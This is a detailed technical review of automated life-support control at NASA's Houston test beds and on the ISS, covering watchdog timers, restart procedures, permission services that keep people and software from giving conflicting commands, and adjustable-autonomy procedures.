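Bonasso and colleagues describe an automatic shutdown in the reverse osmosis subsystem, triggered by high pressure. The other three subsystems also went to standby without a command from a central program, because each one's software responded to conditions it already monitored.

| Subsystem | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Air evaporation | Reverse osmosis is sending no permeate to post-processing | Pump condensate there until the condensate tank is empty |
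| Air evaporation | The brine reservoir is empty | Go to standby |
| Post-processing | The inlet pressure is too low | Turn off the ultraviolet lamps and oxygen concentrator |
| Biological water processor | The gas-liquid separator is filling | Slow the feed pump until it stops |

Post-processing could run for a while after reverse osmosis stopped, because the evaporator was still supplying condensate. The evaporator worked in batches, starting when brine reached the second level switch in its reservoir and running until the lowest switch was dry, so a full reservoir would keep it going for some time.

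The biological processor's usual adjustment of the feed pump eventually stopped the pump, so the processor needed no special rule for this situation.

This arrangement saved the engineers from writing a shutdown procedure for the whole plant, and it worked in much the same way whatever had stopped reverse osmosis. The same rules could also have restarted the plant gradually. Once reverse osmosis started drawing water again, the separator's level would fall and the feed pump would speed up. Permeate would raise the pressure at post-processing, and the next purge would begin to refill the evaporator's reservoir.

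Devices took time to reach standby after the software turned them off. The oxygen concentrator took several minutes to stop, and the evaporator's heaters took ten minutes or more to cool.

### The watchdog timer

None of this worked if the control software had crashed. For example, the reverse osmosis software normally checked that the separator held enough water to draw, but a crash stopped that check. After two crashes left pumps at settings that damaged the plant, the engineers added a watchdog timer, which triggers an action when an expected signal fails to arrive in time.

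They put a timer in each skill manager, the program that ran one subsystem's skills. Its logic, reconstructed from their description, was roughly this:

```
when a message arrives from the sequencer:
    last_contact = current time

at regular intervals:
    if current time - last_contact > 5 minutes:
        put this subsystem into its safe state
```

Each subsystem needed its own safe state. Bonasso and colleagues give two examples:

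- In the evaporator, the skill manager turned off the heaters and the condensate pump.
- In the biological processor, the skill manager switched to "stand alone" operation and turned off both the feed pump and the effluent pump, which carried treated water out.

Stopping the condensate pump removed the danger to the ion exchange beds. In the biological processor, both the inflow and the outflow had to stop. Stopping only the feed pump would have let the outgoing water drain the separator, while stopping only the effluent pump could have overfilled it.

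The timer also had to act before the skill managers crashed, about an hour after the sequencer did. A five-minute limit left plenty of time. When the skill managers crashed, the circuit boards would hold their last settings, which by then would be the safe ones.

Bonasso and colleagues do not explain why they chose five minutes. A much shorter limit might have stopped the plant during a brief network delay, while a longer one would have given a pump more time to empty a tank.

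The timer could detect only a loss of contact, not wrong commands from a sequencer that was still sending messages. It also could not help if a skill manager crashed first, because the timer was part of that program. The skill managers had memory leaks, so such a crash was a real possibility.

The biological processor's skill manager also sent a message to the engineers' displays when it lost contact with the sequencer. An engineer could open a small window to see how long the two had been out of contact. The displays recorded the event and its time in an error log, so engineers could look up the readings from just before the failure.

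### When "off" was not safe

The evaporator could safely sit idle with its heaters and condensate pump off. Turning off the biological processor's pumps also protected the equipment, but it could endanger the bacteria if they went more than five or six hours without feed water.

If the sequencer failed at 11:10 pm, shortly after the last check, the watchdog would stop the feed at about 11:15. By the time staff arrived at 4 or 5 am, the bacteria would have gone 4.75 to 5.75 hours without fresh feed. The safe state might therefore last only just long enough, and if staff were late, it might end before they arrived.

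The margin may have been better than this, because the processor had a recirculation pump as well as a feed pump. If the recirculation pump kept running, water would still have moved past the colonies, though its nutrients would have run down. Bonasso and colleagues do not specify whether the pump kept running. However, "stand-alone" was also the name of a mode in which test engineers could run the processor separately, which suggests that part of the processor stayed active.

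Network failures caused no further damage, which is good evidence that the safe states protected the plant. It doesn't establish how long the bacteria could have gone without feed, especially since staff had already learned to revive colonies after a night without it.

The ordinary standby could cause the same problem more slowly. If reverse osmosis stopped in the evening, the separator would fill and the feed pump would stop, leaving the bacteria without feed until someone repaired the reverse osmosis subsystem.

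The team could instead have kept feeding the bacteria and sent the treated water to the drain, as it had done while the first colonies were growing. This would have kept the bacteria alive for longer, but it would have used up waste water and left pumps running without the sequencer to supervise them. The feed tank could also have run dry overnight.

### Restarting from the last recorded state

After a stoppage, staff originally had to work out by hand what each subsystem had been doing. They had to do this often because of power cuts and hardware failures, and a mistake could start a pump with the wrong valve open. The engineers therefore wrote a procedure that recorded the state of the whole plant every 30 seconds. When the sequencer restarted, it used the last record to determine how to resume.

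Each basic procedure checked a valve or pump before commanding it, so the sequencer did not have to assume that every device was still as the log described it. The sequencer could also skip a step if something outside the procedure had already achieved its result. Both features were part of the original design and helped the software cope with unexpected changes during normal operation.

Bonasso and colleagues illustrate the method with an example in which the reverse osmosis subsystem is stopped 20 minutes into its secondary phase. In the primary phase, the subsystem draws in water and produces permeate in an outer loop of pipe. In the secondary phase, it concentrates the rejected water into brine in an inner loop, ready for the purge.

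If a power cut caused the stop, the valves would have stayed where they were, but the pumps would be off. The restart would go like this:

1. The sequencer reads that reverse osmosis was in the secondary phase and had completed 20 minutes of it.
2. It checks the valves. They are already in the right positions, so it does not turn them.
3. It checks the pumps, finds them off and starts them. A separate monitor prevents the recirculation pump from starting before the feed pump.
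4. It sets the phase timer to 20 minutes instead of zero.
5. It resumes monitoring the secondary phase.

Suppose a technician turned the process valve to "off" during a repair. At the second step, the sequencer would detect that the valve was in the wrong position, turn it to "secondary", and wait for confirmation. The remaining steps would be the same, so the engineers did not need a separate restart procedure for every combination of valve positions that a repair might leave.

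Setting the timer correctly matters because the valves and pumps alone do not show how far the phase has progressed. If the timer restarted from zero, reverse osmosis would concentrate the brine for an extra 20 minutes. If the sequencer skipped to the purge, it would send weaker brine to the evaporator.

### Where a restart could go wrong

With entries every 30 seconds, the log would usually be nearly up to date when the power failed. It was more likely to be out of date after a sequencer failure, because the sequencer ran the logging procedure. Logging would stop as soon as the sequencer broke, but the pumps would keep running until the watchdog timers acted.

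In the reverse osmosis example, the sequencer might break at 20 minutes and the timers stop the pumps at 25. The last log entry would still be 20 minutes, so after the restart the secondary phase would run five minutes too long, a small error in a cycle of about four and a half hours. Without the timers, the pumps could have kept running until staff arrived, as much as six hours later, and the log would have been that far out of date.

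An up-to-date log could also be misleading if someone changed the plant by hand. A technician might drain the inner loop during a repair and refill it with fresh water. The partly concentrated brine would then be gone, so starting the timer at 20 minutes would end the phase too early. This could happen even if the valves and pumps passed their checks and the log accurately showed when reverse osmosis had stopped. Someone would have to correct the software's record before restarting.

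A hand-operated valve left open might eventually cause a low pressure reading, but the software would not be able to identify the valve. The periodic checks for unexpected changes that Kortenkamp and colleagues had recommended could reveal the effects of such a mistake, but a person would still have to find the cause.

Before clearing tubes by hand, staff clicked on the words "Purge By Staff" on the main display to suspend the low-pressure shutdown. The software restored the shutdown after 20 minutes, so it would not stay suspended all night if somebody forgot to turn it back on.

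However, the timer could run out before the work was finished. If a job took 25 minutes, the shutdown could stop the processor while a person was still clearing a tube. This would be safer for the equipment than leaving the protection off, but it could again interrupt the bacteria's feed.

Restoring the pump settings would not revive bacteria that had died during a long power cut. The software might restart the biological processor exactly as the log described and send water through colonies that no longer treated it, so staff would still have to judge whether the bacteria had survived.

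### What the designers required of a handover

In 1998, Dorais and colleagues wrote that life-support software must maintain at least minimal life support while a crew does routine maintenance. Turning off all of a subsystem's pumps might make it safe to repair, but that would not be enough if people, plants or microbes depended on the subsystem and had no other supply.

The other requirements concerned the information each side has at handover. A robot must be able to monitor the effects of what people do, which may take extra sensors and updates to its memory. People must be able to follow what the robot is doing and find out what it has recorded about its surroundings. The paper recommended a joint plan of human and automatic activities to reduce the risk that the robot's information would differ from people's understanding of the situation.

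Schreckenghost repeated these requirements almost word for word in 1999, replacing "robot" with "automated system". She had also co-written the earlier paper, so this extended the same idea to life support but was not independent evidence for it.

Neither paper specifies the tank levels, pressures or valve positions required before a person takes over. If an engineer interrupted a purge, the papers' requirements would help them find out which steps had already happened. The engineer would still have to decide whether to finish the purge before doing anything else.

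Dorais and colleagues also imagined a crew member changing an evaporator wick on Mars. The control software would keep running during the work and give a warning if the person had not turned off the evaporator before removing the wick.

In the 1997 gas test bed, an engineer could reportedly suspend automatic control of either oxygen or carbon dioxide, rearrange the gas flow manually, and then resume automatic control. These manual commands passed through the control software, which made them easier to track than a valve turned by hand. The software could also prompt engineers for laboratory results when no installed sensor provided the information.

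A 2001 demonstration by Malin and Schreckenghost gave a fuller example of a return to automatic control. It used a simulated air system and Livingstone, a fault-diagnosis program from NASA's Ames Research Center. If the heat exchanger turned off unexpectedly, Livingstone inferred the fault from temperature readings, and the sequencer prompted a person to turn the device back on. Normal control resumed only after Livingstone had confirmed from the readings that the fault was gone, even if the person had already reported the repair. The method therefore relied on having a reading that could confirm the repair.

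## How were people and software kept from giving conflicting commands?

Even if a reading is checked before automatic control resumes, a person and the software can give conflicting commands when they act on the plant at the same time. Two commands conflict when each makes sense alone but together they undo each other or cause harm. For example, a technician might switch off a pump to replace a tube. The software could then detect that a required pump has stopped and restart it, which could injure the technician.

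During the tests, the engineers handled each conflict by suspending the automatic action that would interfere with a particular job. Afterwards they designed a general service that gave one person at a time permission to act on part of a plant.

### Carbon dioxide in the plant chamber

The carbon dioxide that fed the wheat could harm staff who entered the plant chamber to plant or harvest. In their 2002 article, Schreckenghost and colleagues cited this work as an example of a job for which people had to suspend automatic control.

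The article describes engineers suspending the injection themselves. It doesn't describe a device that blocked the injection whenever somebody opened the chamber. Schreckenghost had listed interlocks that could suspend all control for safety, and one of them may have covered this case. If none did, protection depended on somebody in the control room knowing that staff were about to go in. The test's rules helped by requiring all commands to the gas system to come from that room.

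Forgetting to suspend the carbon dioxide injection would have endangered people, and forgetting to resume it would have left the wheat short of the gas. Suspending it probably did the crop little harm, because the wheat took up about as much carbon dioxide as 1.1 people breathe out, and one or two people working in the chamber would have supplied roughly that much. The software kept monitoring carbon dioxide during a suspension, so it could still warn of a dangerous level.

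### Twenty minutes without a shutdown

In the water test bed, staff clicked "Purge By Staff" so that the low-pressure shutdown would not interrupt them while they cleared tubes by hand. Bonasso and colleagues designed the click to set a flag, a marker in the sequencer's memory, and start a 20-minute timer. The shutdown procedure checked for the flag before acting, and the timer removed the flag when it ran out.

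The timer ran for a fixed time, however long the work took. If a purge took eight minutes, the shutdown stayed suspended for another twelve. If the person had left a valve open, the software would only issue a warning during that time, and the person might already have left the laboratory. When the flag expired, the shutdown would stop the processor if the pressure was still too low. Bonasso and his co-authors do not say whether staff could remove the flag early.

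Someone whose work was about to run past 20 minutes might click the text again, but the article doesn't say whether a second click would cancel the first timer. If it only started a new one, a person who clicked again at 15 minutes would expect protection until 35, but the old timer would still remove the flag at 20.

The flag may not have prevented another conflict, since the article mentions it only in connection with the low-pressure shutdown. Near the end of the test, the scheduler was raising the airflow in one tube every hour to clear it. If the scheduler ignored the flag, a 20-minute purge begun at a random time had at least a one-in-three chance of overlapping with an automatic clearing, which could have sent a blast of air through the tube the person was working on.

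### Asking for permission

The flag handled one foreseen job and one shutdown, but it could not stop two people from interfering with each other. In 2002, Schreckenghost and colleagues proposed a broader solution as part of the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction environment, a set of programs that connected people to the control software. The environment gave each user a personal software assistant, called an Ariel agent. When a person wanted to give a command, the extent of their authority would depend on how much of the plant the command affected.

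Martin and colleagues described an implemented version in 2004. They distinguished manual actions, such as turning a valve by hand, from mediated actions, in which a person instructs the software to turn it. Automated actions are those the software takes in normal operation without any request. The service authorised manual and mediated actions as follows:

1. A person uses their Ariel agent to request permission for a particular job.
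2. The service examines a stored model of the job to find which parts of the plant it affects. It also compares the current state of eight valves and ten pumps with the state the job requires.
3. If nobody else has permission for an overlapping part of the plant, the service grants the request.
4. The control software prepares the plant. If a step needs a hand-operated device, the service asks the person to do it and waits for confirmation.
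5. The service tells the person that the plant is ready, and the person does the job.
6. The person releases the permission, and the service tells the control software that the job no longer needs the special configuration.

The service ran separately from the control software, so that handling requests would not take computing time from urgent control tasks. It supported four jobs:

- **Clearing the biological processor's tubes by hand.** Water has to be flowing, and the software suspends the shutdowns for tube pressure.
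- **An extra cleaning of the reverse osmosis membranes.** The subsystem has to shut down first. This was the only mediated job, because the software did the cleaning itself once a person had ordered it.
- **Replacing those membranes.** Reverse osmosis shuts down, and the subsystems before and after it go to standby.
- **Calibrating the biological processor's pressure sensors**, about every three months. The processor goes to standby, disconnected from the subsystems downstream.

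With this arrangement, a person clearing tubes could keep the permission for as long as the work took, whether eight minutes or 25, instead of relying on a fixed 20-minute timer. But Martin and colleagues mention no time limit, so if someone forgot to release the permission, the shutdowns might stay suspended all night. The timer had prevented that.

### Who gets permission?

The service treated the plant as a hierarchy, with the whole water system at the top and its four subsystems below. Let Auth(*a*, *x*) mean that *a* has permission to act on part *x*. When *b* asks for permission to act on *x*, the rule is:

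```
grant Auth(b, x) only if nobody has permission for:
    x itself
    any part of x
    anything that contains x
```

The table follows three invented engineers through a series of requests.

| Request | Permissions already held | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for reverse osmosis | None | Granted |
| Ben asks for post-processing | Ana: reverse osmosis | Granted, because neither subsystem contains the other |
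| Carla asks for the whole plant | Ana: reverse osmosis; Ben: post-processing | Denied, because the plant contains both |
| Ana and Ben finish, and Carla asks again | None | Granted |
| Ben asks for post-processing again | Carla: whole plant | Denied, because the plant contains post-processing |

One central program kept the list of permissions and handled requests one at a time. Nobody could start preparing the plant before receiving permission, so two people who asked at the same moment could not both start reconfiguring the same subsystem.

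Martin and colleagues write that a permission blocks a request only if another person holds it, but in their symbolic version of the rule, it blocks the request no matter who holds it. Under the symbolic version, Ana could not get permission for a second job on reverse osmosis before releasing her permission for the first. They do not say which version the program followed.

The control software held no permissions, although the designers planned to add them. The rule therefore prevented conflicts between people but could not reserve a subsystem for the software during a critical operation. If Ana asked for reverse osmosis during an automatic purge, the service could report that valves and pumps were in the wrong state for it, but the rule would not block her request.

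### How much of this did anyone use?

The engineers used the purge flag in the running plant, but the published accounts don't report that they used the authorization service there. *Helping Humans*, by Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, reports that an early version of the wider environment went into service with the water test bed in April 2002. The plant stopped on 15 April, so this trial lasted two weeks at most. Development then continued on a simulation.

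A longer trial, from January 2004 to January 2005, tested the post-processing subsystem on its own with new resin beds and lamps. *Situation Awareness of Onboard System Autonomy*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson, lists command authorization among the environment's functions, but its results concern detecting events, notifying engineers and summarising what had happened. Another paper by Schreckenghost and colleagues, written as this trial was starting, lists the planned functions as notification, schedule management and logging.

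The trial could hardly have tested the authorization service as Martin and colleagues described it, because all four jobs it supported involved the biological processor or reverse osmosis, and the trial used neither.

| Feature | Status in the published accounts |
|---|---|
| Suspending carbon dioxide injection | Used in the 1997 gas test |
| Staff purge flag | Used in the water test from about halfway through |
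| Notifying engineers of events | Used in the 2004–2005 trial |
| Authorization for four jobs | Implemented by 2004, with no reported use on a running plant |
| Emergency override | Accounts from 2004 disagree |
| Permissions for the control software; checks on a person's qualifications | Planned |
| Commands from outside the laboratory | Planned in 2002, and not tried in the water test |

Martin and colleagues give no counts of requests, refusals or prevented conflicts. They report that the rule's caution was not a disadvantage in the "small set of actions and scenarios" they considered. This is weak evidence that it would not be a disadvantage in a busy plant, where more people would ask for permission at the same time.

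### Permissions that cover too much or too little

The designers knew that the service would sometimes refuse harmless requests. Ideally, it would let two jobs run together if their configurations were compatible and no action in one affected a component or reading involved in the other. This would require a detailed model of every job, but the existing models left out details such as required pressures, and there were no models of the manual steps. The service therefore reserved a whole subsystem if a job affected any part of it, and the whole plant if a job affected several subsystems or the flow between them.

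Under this rule, replacing the reverse osmosis membranes would reserve the whole plant. With the other subsystems on standby, it might be a good time to replace a lamp in post-processing, but the service would refuse permission.

The reserved area could also be too small. For most manual jobs, the service worked out the affected parts only from the steps that prepared the plant. Suppose a job's preparation involves only the biological processor, but the technician then drains the gas-liquid separator by hand. The service would reserve the biological processor and could still give someone else permission to run reverse osmosis, which draws its water from the separator. The reverse osmosis software checks the separator's level, so it might prevent damage, but the service would not have detected the conflict. Martin and colleagues found that jobs could interfere with each other even when they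 required compatible configurations.

The service covered only the four jobs that had models, which did not include changing the evaporator's wick, for instance. Martin and colleagues concluded that people should be able to add procedures after a system goes into service, preferably without stopping it, because designers cannot predict every job.

### Refusals and emergencies

When the service refused a person's request, it listed the existing permissions that blocked the request and the valves and pumps that were in the wrong state. The person was supposed to wait, but could also ask the holder of a blocking permission to release it.

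The service could not enforce a refusal. Some mediated commands needed a password, but anyone could walk up to the plant and switch off a pump. People could also bypass the service. Martin and colleagues expected people to use it because it reduced the risk of conflict and prepared the plant for them. They were wary of a strict lockout because it might stop someone from taking urgent action on a life-support system.

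An emergency override would let a person proceed despite a refusal. In 2004, Schreckenghost and colleagues wrote that the service already allowed this, but Martin and colleagues wrote that they were still building it, along with rules for notifying the people affected. Martin and colleagues' account is more convincing because it describes the service in far more detail. Schreckenghost and Bonasso helped write both papers, so the first, shorter one may have described the intended design as if it were finished.

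An override can bring back the conflict that the refusal prevented. Suppose Ana has opened the reverse osmosis subsystem to replace its membranes. Ben sees the separator filling, so he overrides the refusal and starts the feed pump to draw the water down. The pump pushes water into the equipment Ana has open. A message to Ana might come too late if she is looking at the membranes instead of a screen.

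Such messages could be unreliable, as happened in the 2004–2005 trial. Engineers who did not otherwise need a pager forgot to carry it, replace its batteries or turn it on. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson report that this delayed some important notices by as much as ten hours. Ana would be easier to reach than an engineer at home, but before starting the pump, Ben would still need to know that she had received the message.

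Overrides also complicate the return to normal operation. Schreckenghost and colleagues described the service as restoring the control software's former state when a person released permission. That is simple for one job, but suppose two overlapping jobs both need the same pump off. Preparing for the first job turns the pump off, so it is already off when preparation for the second begins. If the service restores the pump when the first person finishes, the pump will start while the second person is still working.

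To prevent this, the service has to check whether another job still needs a setting before changing it back. Martin and colleagues had preliminary algorithms for deciding which changes to undo, but were still working on the problem.

### Work the software cannot observe

Even a well-defined permission depends on accurate information about what a person has done by hand. When the service asked for confirmation of a manual step, a person could turn the wrong valve and confirm the step, believing they had done it correctly.

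The wider environment also tried to determine whether people had started or finished their assigned tasks. *Helping Humans* ranks the evidence from strongest to weakest:

1. Plant readings that show the effect of the action.
2. Records of manual tasks carried out through a computer.
3. A person's movement to the place where the task should happen.
4. The scheduled time, together with whether the person had looked at the task in their schedule.

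In 2004, Schreckenghost and colleagues instead called a person's acknowledgement "conclusive". An acknowledgement is good evidence that the person believes the task is finished, but a reading from the life-support hardware is better evidence that the action worked. If someone reports closing a valve and water is still flowing through it, the software should not rely on the report.

An engineer's location was especially weak evidence of whether they were working on a particular valve. The prototype tracked people outdoors by satellite, but the signal did not reach inside buildings, so the software used each person's last outdoor position to estimate which building they had entered. If an engineer with a repair task entered the water laboratory, the software could infer that the repair had begun, but not which device the engineer was touching.

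People could correct a mistaken record. If the software had not yet marked a task complete, a correction could lead to an immediate new plan. Otherwise, the planner would not reschedule the task until the end of the day, and unfinished work could be counted as done until then.

The prototype also tried to make sure someone took responsibility for each repair. It assigned the task to the engineer on duty and asked for an acknowledgement. If none arrived in time, it reassigned the task to a backup engineer. This could cause a conflict if the first engineer had started work without acknowledging the task. Both engineers might then try to repair the same subsystem, and the authorization service would help only if they asked for permission before starting work.

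### Commands from outside the laboratory

Security concerns ruled out remote commands in the water test, though Bonasso and colleagues recall several times when it would have been convenient for a control engineer, or even the project manager, to restart a subsystem from home or the office. They named three problems to solve before allowing remote commands: confirming the sender's identity and authorisation, handling conflicting commands from two authorised people, and promptly telling the sender what the command had done.

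The 2002 design for the environment included remote commands, with checks on users' identities and a way to resolve conflicts between people in different places. By the 2004–2005 trial, engineers could connect to the environment from home through a secure connection. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and Hudson describe engineers using this access to follow events and investigate problems, but do not report anyone sending commands to the plant from outside.

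Checking identities would keep strangers out but would not prevent accidents between authorised colleagues. An engineer at home can't look at a pump before starting it, as one in the laboratory can, and has to rely on sensor readings and the list of permissions. Neither would show that a technician had begun work on the pump without asking the service.

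## Did later life-support systems adopt these lessons?

Unlike the water test bed, which nobody could command from outside the laboratory, the life-support equipment on the International Space Station receives most of its commands from outside the station. *Managing Life Support Systems Using Procedures* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost, 2007) describes ground controllers who follow written instructions and send thousands of commands a year, while onboard software handles some safety functions.

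In the Houston test beds, the engineers had started with software that could run most of a plant and then let people take over single tasks. The station posed the opposite problem, because people already did the work and software could take it over only a step at a time. After 2002 the 3T engineers worked on both problems. They used a new version of 3T to run another water-recovery machine, and they began rewriting station instructions so that either a person or a computer could carry out each step.

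### The cascade distiller

Honeywell built the cascade distiller, which spins wastewater in a vacuum and distils it in five stages. *Cascade Distillation Subsystem Development* reports that a first round of testing at Johnson Space Center ended in fiscal year 2008.

According to Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, the 3T team redesigned its control system for this work, replacing large computer racks with small controllers embedded in the hardware and including spare controllers so the system could reconfigure itself after a failure. The new design addressed the weakness exposed in 2000, when a single failing power supply starved the bacteria.

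Bonasso (2008), in *A Distributed 3T Control System to Manage Readiness Testing*, describes a year-long test in which 3T ran the distiller continuously. People could intervene in part or all of the system. The designers had thus kept partial handovers, though Bonasso does not say in the summary how often anyone used them.

NASA's later improvements to the distiller concerned the machinery. After a 2009 comparison of distillation systems, engineers redesigned the distiller's bearings and rotor to make it more reliable and also reduced its power use, as Callahan, Pensinger and Sargusingh report in *Cascade Distiller System Performance Testing Interim Results*.

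### How one step changes hands

On the station, a "procedure" was a document for people to follow rather than steps for a sequencer to run. Controllers wrote it in Microsoft Word and read it on one screen while sending commands from others. The procedure for starting the equipment that cleans the station's air was 19 pages long. In its first step, the controller had to open several displays in turn to find a power switch, press a button to close the switch, and check that the reading had changed.

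In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy* (2006), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost proposed a procedure format that both people and computers could use. Each step would keep its text and add the conditions that must hold before it starts, the command to send, and the reading that shows it has worked.

The 2007 paper gives an example from the distiller, a procedure for filling one of its loops with purified water. In simplified form:

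```
Fill the cold loop
    before starting: distiller turning at 1,200 rpm
    time limit: 60 seconds
    1. apply vacuum to the distiller
    2. open the valve to the product tank
    3. open the purified-water valve
    4. wait until the loop is full
    5. close the purified-water valve
```

A setting determines who does the work. The 2007 paper and *Adjustable Autonomy with NASA Procedures*, by Schreckenghost, Bonasso and colleagues, describe the options.

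| Setting | Who checks the distiller's speed first | Who operates the valves | How the procedure moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Software | A person | The software prompts the person and waits for them to report that they have finished |
| Consent | Software | Software, once a person agrees | If the person refuses, the procedure stops |
| Automatic | Software | Software | The software checks the readings for the expected effect |

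The setting can apply to a whole procedure, one step or a single instruction. An instruction without its own setting inherits that of the step or procedure containing it, so an engineer could make the whole procedure automatic and keep only the purified-water valve manual. Some settings are fixed in advance. A step stays manual if the software can't perform it or can't confirm it, and flight rules can require a person's approval.

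The procedure contains both methods from the start, so changing the setting does not change the procedure. This avoids the costly recertification that a revised procedure needs in space flight. It also avoids a problem from the water test bed, where someone had to write new code before staff could purge tubes without triggering a shutdown.

The example still has a familiar problem with timers. If the 60-second limit also applied to a person, the procedure could fail while they were still working. If time ran out after the third instruction, the purified-water valve would be open, and the published outline has no instruction to close it in that case.

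The engineers had also narrowed the idea. In the 2006 paper, a person would be able to switch between manual and automatic control partway through a procedure, as people could on the test beds. Schreckenghost and her co-authors describe choosing the settings before the procedure starts.

### Trials of shared procedures

The first demonstration, in 2006, covered only three steps of a procedure for a fault in the station's power system. The engineers translated the steps by hand for the sequencer and ran them on a simple simulation.

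Schreckenghost and colleagues then made a power switch trip unexpectedly in a detailed simulation of the station, cutting off the equipment it supplied. They used a 16-step procedure to find the cause and close the switch again if that was safe, running it once with every step manual and once with eight steps automatic. The procedure worked both times without any change to its text.

That answered the main question, which was whether one procedure could serve both purposes. The engineers also thought the partly automatic run was faster, because nobody had to search through displays for the readings, but they called this evidence anecdotal and gave no times. Two runs of one fault are also too few to tell whether people make fewer mistakes with the new system.

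The engineers tried the same method with a robot called Centaur, which a person supervised remotely with a delay of five to ten seconds. For example, the person confirmed that the robot's base was ready to move, and the software then sent the command. The engineers had written 16 procedures and tried five of them by the time they published.

*Adjustably Automated Ground Control Procedure Execution for ECLSS Systems* (Kortenkamp, Bell and Schreckenghost) describes a 2012 trial that timed a 15-step procedure on a simulated version of the station's carbon dioxide equipment. The procedure took about six and a half minutes with the existing displays and about three with a new viewer that put live readings and command buttons beside the instructions. Automatic execution was no faster than the new viewer because the engineers had slowed it down so that a person could supervise.

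All of the measured time saved therefore came from a better display. Automation might still free the person to do something else, but not if they have to watch every step. The paper does not report how many people took part or how often they repeated the procedure, so the times are only a rough guide.

The 2012 software also gave people finer control. An operator could make automatic execution wait for approval at a chosen point, skip an instruction that did not apply, or restart from a chosen step after a failure. The authors wrote that their tools were in use for "a subset of ISS procedures", but did not specify whether software was carrying out the steps or people were using the tools only to write and read the procedures.

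Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe a later experiment on the station itself in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*. For seven months, the crew managed some laptops and an instrument that measures organic carbon in drinking water. Ground staff normally scheduled the instrument's use and diagnosed its faults, but the crew now did this with software that suggested tasks, flagged unusual readings and recommended what to do next.

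The crew judged the instrument's condition 15 times and were right 14 times, but 11 of those correct judgments were that it was working normally. They recognised three of the four problems. Four cases are too few to estimate how often a crew would miss a fault.

The experiment moved decisions from the ground to the crew, with software advising them. The instrument tested the water but did not clean it, and the crew spent at most ten minutes a week on the job. The two systems together had 183 data items to monitor, compared with about 170,000 for the whole station. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment looks modest by comparison, but it showed the software working with real flight equipment.

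### The case for better hardware instead

Jones, a systems engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, reviewed about fifty years of attempts to automate life support and concluded that its control had "not been significantly improved". NASA had wanted software to coordinate the whole system and locate faults, but Jones found that this had clearly not happened. The station still used conventional controllers for its separate machines.

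His most concrete evidence comes from the station's water system. A detailed 2004 specification required the system to detect a fault, locate it and recover automatically, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement. Once the station's life-support equipment was in orbit and breaking down, effort moved from controlling the system as a whole to making each subsystem more reliable and easier to maintain.

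In his short entries on 3T, Jones says that the gas software replaced a system that had needed much manual work, and that the water software ran day and night for 16 months. He also accepts that automatic planning and scheduling saved operators time in the test beds. But he complains that none of this research produced advanced control in a working spacecraft.

Jones attributes this partly to how few systems have been built. Only one life-support system of this kind has operated, while car makers have redesigned and automated their products over decades and sold huge numbers of them. He expects life support to borrow control technology from other industries, and he thinks research money should go first to recycling more material and improving reliability.

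Jones also cites a 2003 paper he wrote with Boulanger, which argued that simple, low-level control was adequate and that advanced methods added complexity without clearly adding reliability. The paper is not independent support for his view, but the 3T team was also judging its own work.

The Houston records support Jones on reliability. Hardware failures repeatedly halted the water system, and the scheduling software could not replace a ruined membrane or turn a hand-operated valve. A more reliable pump can avoid the repair entirely, while better software can only find the fault sooner or keep the rest of the plant running. Even the most successful addition to the water software, which cleared the tubes every hour, used a simple rule.

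The deleted requirement is weaker evidence against the 3T team's main idea. In the test beds, automatic shutdowns detected bad readings and stopped equipment, but people did most of the diagnosis. The 2006 decision suggests that NASA could not easily automate that diagnosis, but it does not show that software could not run a working plant while a person took over one task.

Better hardware also does not remove the work of operating equipment that is working. Many of the commands sent by the station's controllers start machines, reconfigure them or calibrate sensors. Jones himself writes that normal operation takes considerable human effort. How much NASA should spend on control software depends on how that effort compares with the effort repairs take, but his review does not give hours for either.

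Jones's view also depends on how closely the machines affect one another. In a 1966 test with people in a closed chamber, the chamber's air was a large store of oxygen and carbon dioxide, so the machines did not need precise coordination. Jones expects a system with smaller stores and more recycling to need more capable control. The gas test bed had already faced this kind of coordination problem when the crew and the incinerator competed for the oxygen the wheat produced.

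### Why mission managers distrust autonomy

Freed and colleagues, who included Bonasso and Kortenkamp from the 3T team, explained the lack of adoption differently. They wrote that most mission managers regarded such software as an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it.

They thought this caution was understandable. Software that makes complicated decisions is hard to inspect and test. Researchers often build it to publish something new, and its quality may be too low for flight. If a team builds it for one mission, that mission is the first to use it. Airlines can test automation on many flights with pilots ready to take over, but space missions offer few such chances.

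Their best-known example is Remote Agent, control software that flew on NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft. Its designers meant it to control the spacecraft for the whole mission, but managers limited it to partial control during two weeks when a failure would do less harm. Even then, one part of the software stopped because two of its processes were waiting for each other. Researchers had already found five similar timing errors in another part of the software, all of which extensive ordinary testing had missed.

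Freed and his co-authors considered a long record of use the best way to earn trust. This creates a circular problem, because software cannot build up a record in space until a manager agrees to fly it. They proposed two ways around it. One was long operation on the ground, for which they used the water test bed as their example. The other was to give software a little more freedom at a time:

1. Let it adjust the timing of commands.
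2. Let it change their order.
3. Let it choose between methods of reaching a goal.
4. Let it decide which goals to pursue.
5. Let it interrupt and resume tasks.

A manager could stop at any point on this list. Procedures with a setting for each step also allow gradual automation, since a controller could automate a few checks and leave every command manual.

The water test bed is good evidence that a team can learn to trust software by using it. It is also a reason for caution, because the corrupted packet that led to the ruined membranes arrived after months of operation, and a spacecraft crew might not have had replacements.

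A long operating record is also weaker evidence of reliability if the software changes. By 2007 the 3T team had completely redesigned its control system for the distiller. The redesign may have been better, but years of running the old version did not test the reliability of the new computers and the connections between them.

These explanations overlap with Jones's. With only one station in orbit, there are few chances to improve the controls or to show managers how they work in practice. Freed and colleagues based their account on their experience and noted that nobody had yet comprehensively studied what prevented adoption.

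### Comparing Houston with 445 dives

The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution operates an underwater robot, Sentry, whose set of records is much larger than Houston's. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (2026), Thierauf and Scheutz examined reports from 445 of Sentry's dives, covering about 5,400 hours.

Sentry's operators write a short account after each dive. Thierauf and Scheutz extracted these accounts with a program and had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, classify what had gone wrong. The models agreed completely on 264 of 387 classifications (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 themselves.

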